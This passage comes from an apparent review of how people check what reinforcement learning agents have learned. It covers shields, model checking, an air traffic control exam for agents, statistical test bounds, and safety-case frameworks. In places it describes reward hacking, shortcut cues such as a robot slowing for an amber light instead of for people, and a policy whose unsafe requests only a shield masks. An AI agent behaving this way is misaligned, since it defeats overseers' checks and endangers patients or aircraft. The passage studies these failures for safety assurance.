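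*Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses people's preferences while training the readable policy, whereas earlier methods collected feedback only after training. The method alternates between running an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate policies, and asking the user questions. It uses the answers to update an estimate of the user's preferences, which guides the next round of candidates, and then uses those candidates to form the next questions.

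There are infinitely many possible policies, so the method describes each one by a limited set of attributes. For example, two policies with similar performance may differ in how intuitive they are or how easily a person can intervene. The method skips comparisons in which one policy is better on every attribute, because the answer would be obvious.

In two test environments, this produced policies that matched the preferences better and needed fewer questions. The preferences were synthetic, so the experiments do not show whether real people can express a strategy in this way. Users can also influence only the attributes that the designers included. But anyone checking what the agent learned can read the policy that will run, which avoids the main weakness of a copy.

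### From a rule to a shield

A proof requires a precise rule. Suppose the hospital wants its robot to follow this one: after a person appears, speed stays low until they leave. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the rule could be

G(person → X(slow ∨ ¬person)).

G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Whenever a person is present, at the next step either the robot is slow or the person has gone. The robot therefore has one step to brake.

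The proof also requires a model of what can happen. In this model, the robot has three speeds, of which 1 is slow, and can change speed by one level per step. A person can appear or leave at any step.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield by treating the rule and the model as a game. The environment chooses whether a person is present, and the robot responds with an action. A program finds all the states from which the robot can keep to the rule whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states:

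| Current speed | Nobody present | Person present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold or accelerate | Hold |
| 2 | Hold or brake | Brake |
| 3 | Brake | No action is safe |

A robot that starts at speed 1 will never reach speed 3. The rule allows speed 3 in an empty corridor, but the robot could not slow down in time if a person appeared there. Shields generally plan ahead in this way. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre water tank has a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank contains more than 93 litres.

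### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If the robot needs two steps to brake on a wet floor and the model doesn't account for this, the robot can break the rule even with the shield switched on. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game by having the robot win automatically if the environment does something the model excludes. The proof also assumes that the robot's person detector works, but the detector may be responding to the amber light instead of to people.

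The guarantee also covers only the written rule. A trainer who took over whenever the robot sped past patients may also have wanted it to leave them room, but a robot that brushes past a patient at speed 1 still satisfies the rule.

Even perfect compliance with the rule is weak evidence of what the agent has learned. For example, a policy might request acceleration at every step. In an empty corridor, the robot reaches speed 2 and the shield holds it there. When a person appears, the shield makes the robot brake and keeps it at speed 1 until they leave. The robot behaves exactly like one that has learned to travel at speed 2 and slow down for people, so its return and safety cost are the same.

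Training with a shield can easily produce such a policy. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designers can give the agent the reward that the safe replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the agent then "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions". The designers can instead penalise the agent for choosing the unsafe action, but this does not guarantee that the final policy avoids it. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

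The hospital could find out more by recording which actions the robot requests before the shield intervenes, or by running the robot without the shield in a simulator. If the robot rarely requests a forbidden action, it has probably learned to follow the rule, although it may be relying on the wrong cue. This shield blocks actions for a stated reason, unlike the Blocker in the Atari experiments, which learned from examples of human decisions.

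### Checking a trained policy

Model checking can examine the policy without a shield. Once the policy π determines every action, only chance remains in the model, and a program can calculate the probability of breaking the rule. It works backwards from the end:

r_h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × r_{h−1}(s′).

Here r_h(s) is the risk from state s with h steps left, and P is the probability of moving to each possible next state s′. The risk is 1 in any state that breaks the rule, and 0 in any other state when no steps remain.

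Policy B fails whenever the amber light does, which happens in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with a person. Its risk of failing at least once is 0.001 with one encounter left, 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999 with two, and 63 per cent with 1,000. The program calculates this without any test runs. But if the engineers leave light failures out of the model, the same calculation gives policy B a risk of exactly zero. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so someone still has to check whether the model includes the conditions that could distinguish the trainer's reason from the shortcut.

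Model checking also becomes difficult as the number of states grows. The taxi study described earlier could check 100 networks because its world was small. Some tools can analyse a network directly, but they are slow. Bastani and colleagues asked how much the inputs to a Pong policy could change before its action did. Their method took under 3 seconds per state for a decision tree. For a network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

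### Explaining the shield

A shield can be as hard to understand as a neural network, because it is usually a huge table of allowed actions. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the table into a series of small trees. They first calculate the risk of each action, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. An action is safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold that the user chooses. This divides the states into four categories, shown here for the hospital robot with a threshold of zero:

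| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is safe | Speed 1, nobody present |
| Critical | Some actions are safe | Speed 2, nobody present |
| Dangerous | No action is safe, but the rule is still intact | Speed 3, person present |
| Unsafe | The agent has broken the rule | Speed 2, one step after a person appeared and stayed |

The first tree shows which category a state belongs to, and the second shows which actions the shield allows there. A third tree shows what could follow from a forbidden action. For example, to explain why the robot is forbidden to accelerate from speed 2 in an empty corridor, the third tree would show the robot reaching speed 3, a person appearing, and the robot still moving at speed 2 a step later despite braking.

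The trees are much smaller than the table. For a simulated car on a three-lane highway with variable speed, the shield had 232,216 entries, and a single tree for the whole shield had 555 nodes. The first tree in the new method had 57 nodes, and the second had 45 on average. Rieder and colleagues use size to measure how understandable the trees are, and have not yet tested them on people. Such tests would be worthwhile, because participants in the Ms. Pac-Man study were often confident about explanations they had misread.

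The trees also describe the shield, not the policy it guards. They would be the same for a robot that slows down by itself and for one that requests acceleration at every step. Rieder and colleagues plan to focus future explanations on the states the trained policy visits often. Supervisors would then learn more about the risks the agent encounters, but they would still need the record of its requests to know how it would behave without the shield.

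## Expert examination and the safety case

Before trainee air traffic controllers can handle real aircraft, instructors assess their technique as well as their results. Instructors can examine an agent in the same way. They don't need a written reward or access to the policy's inner workings, because they compare the agent's behavior with the technique they teach. The deployer then has to combine their verdict with other evidence, such as proofs and test results, including those from altered environments. Deployers usually do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

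### An air traffic control exam for machines

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted an exam from the course that the British air traffic control company NATS gives its new trainees. The course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional piece of airspace called Medway. UK regulations set its objectives. In 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the team decided which objectives a machine should meet, and kept four areas of competence:

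| Competency | What instructors look for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart, and would do so even without further instructions |
| Controlling | Instructions are timely and suit each aircraft's performance |
| Planning | Plans allow for traffic that has yet to arrive |
| Coordination | Aircraft leave the airspace at the place and height agreed with the neighbouring controllers |

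The team left out radio communication and human factors such as a trainee's resilience after mistakes.

Developers could practise on the training exercises but could not see the exam exercises. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watched, graded each competency on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then considered the reports as a whole and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent had to be satisfactory in all four competencies. There was no fixed pass mark, so a small isolated error would probably not fail an agent, but a pattern of errors could.

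The exam ran on a simulator that combines data from NATS's systems with a model of how aircraft move (*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, 2026). To check that the simulator reproduced the college's exercises, Carvell and colleagues replayed the instructions from 46 trainee sessions. The average horizontal error was about a quarter of a nautical mile or less. In each exercise, at least 92 per cent of the aircraft stayed within half the required separation of their original paths. The team checked the remaining aircraft by hand, in case an error had created or removed a conflict.

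### Safe results, unsafe technique

Neither of the two agents in the exam was trained with reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon uses an optimiser to search for efficient flight paths that meet the safety and exit requirements. The table shows the assessor's verdicts, with "pass" for satisfactory and "fail" for unsatisfactory.

| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
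|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the required separation, but it failed on safety because, in several situations, its instructions kept aircraft apart only if everything went as predicted. For example, a controller might clear one aircraft to climb through the height of another, expecting it to be safely above before their paths cross. If the pilot responds late or the aircraft climbs slowly, the two could come too close. NATS teaches trainees to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until it has passed, so the two stay separated even if the controller does nothing more.

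Hawk had the same weakness. Its aircraft also kept separation throughout, but the assessor counted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. A safety cost that added 1 for each loss of separation would have been zero for both agents.

The exam also shows how an agent's design affects its technique. Falcon's designers constrained its optimiser to meet the agreed exit conditions, and Falcon scored perfectly on coordination. However, it tended to look for highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable ones instructors teach. Instructors recognised Hawk's instructions more easily because experts had helped write its rules.

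Between the two exams, Hawk's developers used the assessor's comments to revise it. In the first exam, Hawk had failed three times to get an aircraft to its agreed exit height, and its plans had been short-term. The developers made it give exit heights more priority, detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In the second exam, every aircraft left at the right height. The assessor's comments were also a form of human guidance, but they went to the developers instead of a learning algorithm. The study describes only one set of three exam exercises, so both exams apparently used the same ones, and some of Hawk's improvement may be specific to them.

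### How far to trust the examiners

Carvell and colleagues also tested whether instructors agree with each other. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Spearman's rho, which compares two instructors' rankings on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order, averaged 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

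The two figures are nearly the same piece of evidence. If m raters give no tied scores, then

average rho = (mW − 1) / (m − 1),

which is 0.58 for seven raters and a W of 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, agreement was far lower, so chance cannot explain it. Instructors were as consistent about machines as about people.

This is moderate agreement, and it matters most when few people do the grading. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings as

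kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the reliability of a single rating. If r is 0.59, an average of three instructors has a reliability of 0.81 and an average of seven has 0.91. In the exam, one instructor graded each run. More instructors would make the grades considerably more reliable, but would also take more of their time.

Instructors may also agree with each other but be wrong, since they might all mark down an unfamiliar technique that is as safe as their own. That could account for some of Falcon's low grades for controlling. Unfamiliarity is less likely to explain its failure on safety, because an arrangement that works only if nobody is late is a real hazard.

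The main advantage of grading an agent's technique is that each run provides more information. Suppose an agent fails to ensure separation twice per run, and each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of separation. An instructor could see the fault within half an hour, while someone who counted only losses would wait about 500 runs for the first loss.

However, good technique is weaker evidence about a neural network than about a person. An instructor who watches a trainee stop a climb in time can reasonably assume that the trainee understands why, and the college also sets written and oral exams. A network could take the same action in response to a cue that occurs only in Medway. Examiners would notice this only if some exercises separated the cue from the danger, as in the altered-environment tests described earlier. The exam exercises came from a course for people, so nobody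 designed them to do this.

### An agent that learned by reinforcement

The same project has trained air traffic control agents by reinforcement learning. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, wrote some of the controllers' priorities into the reward. One part of it penalises the agent for giving instructions too often, because each one takes up a pilot's attention and time on the radio. Another part covers safety:

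r = (d/150 − 1) × e^(−(m/5)²),

where d is the present distance between two aircraft and m is the smallest distance the simulator predicts between them, both in nautical miles. The formula applies when d is less than 150. If the aircraft are 75 miles apart and heading for a collision, the penalty is 0.5. If the simulator predicts that they will pass 5 miles apart, the penalty is 0.18, and at 10 miles it is about 0.01.

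The agent therefore loses points for a dangerous arrangement long before the aircraft are close. This penalty is closer to the instructors' idea of safety than a penalty for losing separation, which Carvell and colleagues criticise in earlier work. But the reward relies on a single prediction and makes no allowance for a pilot who responds late or a change in the wind, which worried Falcon's assessor.

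The agent controlled two aircraft flying at the same height. It chose only 10-degree turns, and the software combined consecutive turns, so seven right turns became one instruction to turn 70 degrees right. In 100 test episodes, the agent lost separation once. Another agent, given the same amount of training but able to choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly, lost separation nine times.

The better agent gave an average of 81 instructions per episode, or about 40 per aircraft, although the reward included a bonus for giving fewer than 30 per aircraft. An instructor would probably mark this down. Carvell and colleagues evaluated the agent on separation and the number of instructions, not in the exam, and its task was much simpler than an exam exercise. They plan to refine the rewards using experts' comments on the behaviour each reward produces.

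### What clean test runs show

Falcon's three runs without a loss of separation are very weak evidence that it would rarely lose separation. If p is the probability of a violation in one episode, and the episodes are independent, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

With three clean episodes, the upper bound on p, the probability that an episode is not clean, is 63 per cent. If p were any higher, three clean episodes would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of occurring.

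A simpler formula works when n is large. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The table shows how many clean episodes it takes to support various claims at this level of confidence.

| Claimed violation rate | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

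Watching 30,000 half-hour air traffic exercises would take 15,000 hours. One instructor watching eight hours a day would need 1,875 working days, or about eight years. Software can check the exercises much faster, but it can only count violations that someone has programmed it to detect.

A single violation raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The reinforcement learning agent that lost separation once in 100 episodes could have a true violation rate as high as 4.7 per cent. An agent with one violation would need about 47,000 episodes in total to support a claim that its rate is below 1 in 10,000.

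Even a rate that low may be too high, because with 200 encounters a day, the hospital robot would speed past someone about once every 50 days.

### What breaks the calculation

The bound applies to one fixed policy. If the agent keeps learning, its behaviour may change, as with the Pong agents that gradually forgot their penalties. Retraining produces a new policy, so the developers have to start counting again.

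Developers can also mislead themselves by testing many versions. Suppose they test 20 versions whose true violation rates are all exactly at the limit. Each has a 5 per cent chance of a clean test, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. They should choose a version first and then test it on new episodes. The same problem arises if they fix a fault after each failed test and rerun the test until the agent passes.

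The test conditions also have to match those of actual use. The robot that slows for the amber light instead of for people could complete 30,000 encounters without a mistake in a simulator where the light never fails. In a hospital where the light is off in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, it would fail at ten times the rate the test appeared to rule out.

Similar episodes can make a test look larger than it is. If 30,000 episodes come from ten ward layouts, they may provide little more information about a new ward than ten episodes would. If only 1 episode in 100 includes a person, 30,000 episodes contain 300 encounters, which puts the bound on failures per encounter at 1 per cent.

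If the software detects only half of the violations, the bound doubles to 6/n. If a shield or a human supervisor was active during the test, the bound applies to the whole system, not the policy alone.

Testers can save time by creating dangerous situations, for example by starting every episode with a person in the corridor. To calculate an overall failure rate, they then have to estimate how often such situations occur in practice.

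### AMLAS-RL

A safety case has to connect such results to a claim about the system. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, propose a procedure for doing so called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an earlier method for systems that learn from fixed sets of data. Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. The procedure has six stages, each of which produces part of the argument:

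1. **Safety scoping.** Engineers describe the system and its surroundings and set safety requirements. The vehicle must arrive before its energy runs out on at least 60 per cent of missions. It must spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide on no more than 10 per cent of missions.
2. **Safety requirements.** They translate these into requirements for the learned component. The agent controls the whole vehicle in this case, so the requirements stay the same.
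3. **Data management.** A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data, so the teams write plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of collecting a dataset. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers cannot see.
4. **Model learning.** The developers design the reward, train the agent and test it. The vehicle earns points for getting closer to its destination and loses points for entering unsafe zones or colliding.
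5. **Verification.** The separate team carries out its plan.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the whole system in realistic scenarios and record the events that lead to any failure.

If the agent fails at one stage, the teams return to an earlier one. This happened to the vehicle:

| | Developers' test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
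| Reached destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Collisions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle met its requirements in the first two tests but failed two of them when it started near the obstacle. They recommend returning to the third stage. The hidden plan was useful because the developers' own test had not checked these difficult starts separately.

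The first two tests are less reassuring than they look. A 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate in the developers' test is roughly

0.602 − 1.645 × √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,000) = 0.577,

so the true rate could easily be below the required 60 per cent. For the same reason, the 57.6 per cent in the third test could be bad luck. The second requirement has a different problem. It limits the time that the vehicle spends in unsafe zones, but the teams checked only the average. An average of 15.9 steps does not show that every mission stayed below 20.

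The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle from another 5,000 trials, and a model checker calculated a success rate of 60.4 per cent. The model's probabilities came from those trials, so the calculation can't reveal dangers that the trials missed.

People need to read the formulas because a model checker does not check whether a formula expresses the intended requirement. The published formulas contain two mistakes. One formula swaps the codes for a collision and a successful arrival, so as written it requires the vehicle to collide on at least 60 per cent of missions. Another subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward collisions. The results suggest that the software used the correct versions.

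AMLAS-RL does not require evidence that the agent adopted anyone's strategy, and all three of the vehicle's requirements concern results. Its closest provision is the advice to look for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through undesirable behavior. For instance, Imrie and colleagues suggest that the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. Such a vehicle could meet all three requirements, so someone would have to notice the problem during deployment tests.

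A team that wants the agent to learn a particular strategy can make it a requirement at the first or second stage, and the later stages would then have to provide evidence for it. A hospital could require its robot to slow for people whether or not the light is on, and the verification team could test this with the light off. AMLAS-RL is well suited to such tests because it hides the verification plan from the developers, so they cannot tune the agent to pass. But whoever writes the requirement or the plan still has to suspect that the robot might rely on the light.

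### SAFE-RL

A team arguing that its system is safe may look mainly for supporting evidence. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this bias by asking questions instead of stating claims. Their framework, SAFE-RL, has three main goals: readiness for the real world, risk management, and human-centred alignment and control. These divide into ten subgoals and 17 questions, and developers must support each answer with evidence.

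Three specialists tried the framework on their own drone and small ground vehicle projects. One question was whether the system can detect situations unlike those in training. The first specialist proposed using the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far each new observation is from the training data. The second acknowledged having no complete answer, which is useful because a checklist of claims might have hidden the gap.

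The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how inputs vary together. If a robot's inputs included "person nearby" and "light on", the measure could flag a person in a corridor with the light off, because the two had always occurred together in training. The robot could then stop or call for help. This would protect patients from a shortcut nobody had suspected, but it would not show what the policy had learned. The measure would probably work less well on raw camera images, where the two facts are not separate inputs.

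Another question was whether the human overseer can see the factors that most affect the agent's behaviour and safety. Two specialists described displays of planned routes, with information such as the distances between drones or the risk of an intrusion. The third said the question did not apply, because only the people training the vehicles would oversee them.

The subgoals of human-centred alignment are that people can take control, have the information they need during operation, and can investigate failures afterwards. Despite the goal's name, none of these is a check that the agent learned what its trainers intended. A separate subgoal asks for a diverse set of training scenarios, which would make shortcuts less likely. SAFE-RL's questions therefore cover the conditions that help an agent learn the intended strategy, and what people can do if it has not. The trial involved only three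 specialists, two of whom co-wrote the paper, so it provides little evidence about whether the questions make systems safer.

### Legal requirements in December 2026

Developers have less reason to collect evidence about strategy if no regulator asks for it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the broadest relevant law, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article does not cover human involvement in training. A robot with a working stop button and a well-informed supervisor could therefore comply even if it had learned to slow for the amber light.

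Neighbouring articles require risk management, technical documentation and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. The documentation has to explain the system's general logic and what its designers wanted it to optimise, but it does not have to prove that the system learned what they intended.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including safety components in electricity supply. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. High-risk systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a new policy would count as a design change.

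Under the same regulation, the term "safety component" does not cover systems intended only to assist users, improve performance or make a service more efficient. A tool that recommends cheaper ways to run a power grid might therefore not count as a safety component, but a system intended to prevent dangerous overloads probably would.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A high-risk system is presumed to comply with the Act if it meets the official European standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Developers still do not know in detail what will count as adequate oversight.

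Robots and aircraft come under separate rules. The 2026 changes moved machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. It must also take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules, but the existing aviation authorities remain in charge.

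The main regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which wants evidence that an AI system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operating domain. This includes robustness testing, monitoring and control over changes to the system. EASA's detailed specifications are still proposals. According to the news site Unmanned Airspace, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is now moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

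The table compares these rules with the British training requirements behind the air traffic control exam.

| Rules | What they ask for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight in operation | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EASA's AI framework | Safe, reliable performance of a declared function | Proposed, with reinforcement learning to follow |
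| UK controller training | Sound technique, as judged by instructors | In force for human trainees |

Only the rules for human trainees require a direct assessment of method. Carvell and colleagues hope to talk to the UK regulator about a more formal framework for machines, but an agent that passed their exam would not currently earn a licence.

The European rules leave some choice of method, because the developer has to state what the system is for and the evidence needed depends on that function. If a hospital robot's declared function is to deliver supplies without hitting anyone, evidence about deliveries and collisions may be enough. If that function includes slowing down for people in any lighting, the developer also has to show what the robot does in a dark corridor.
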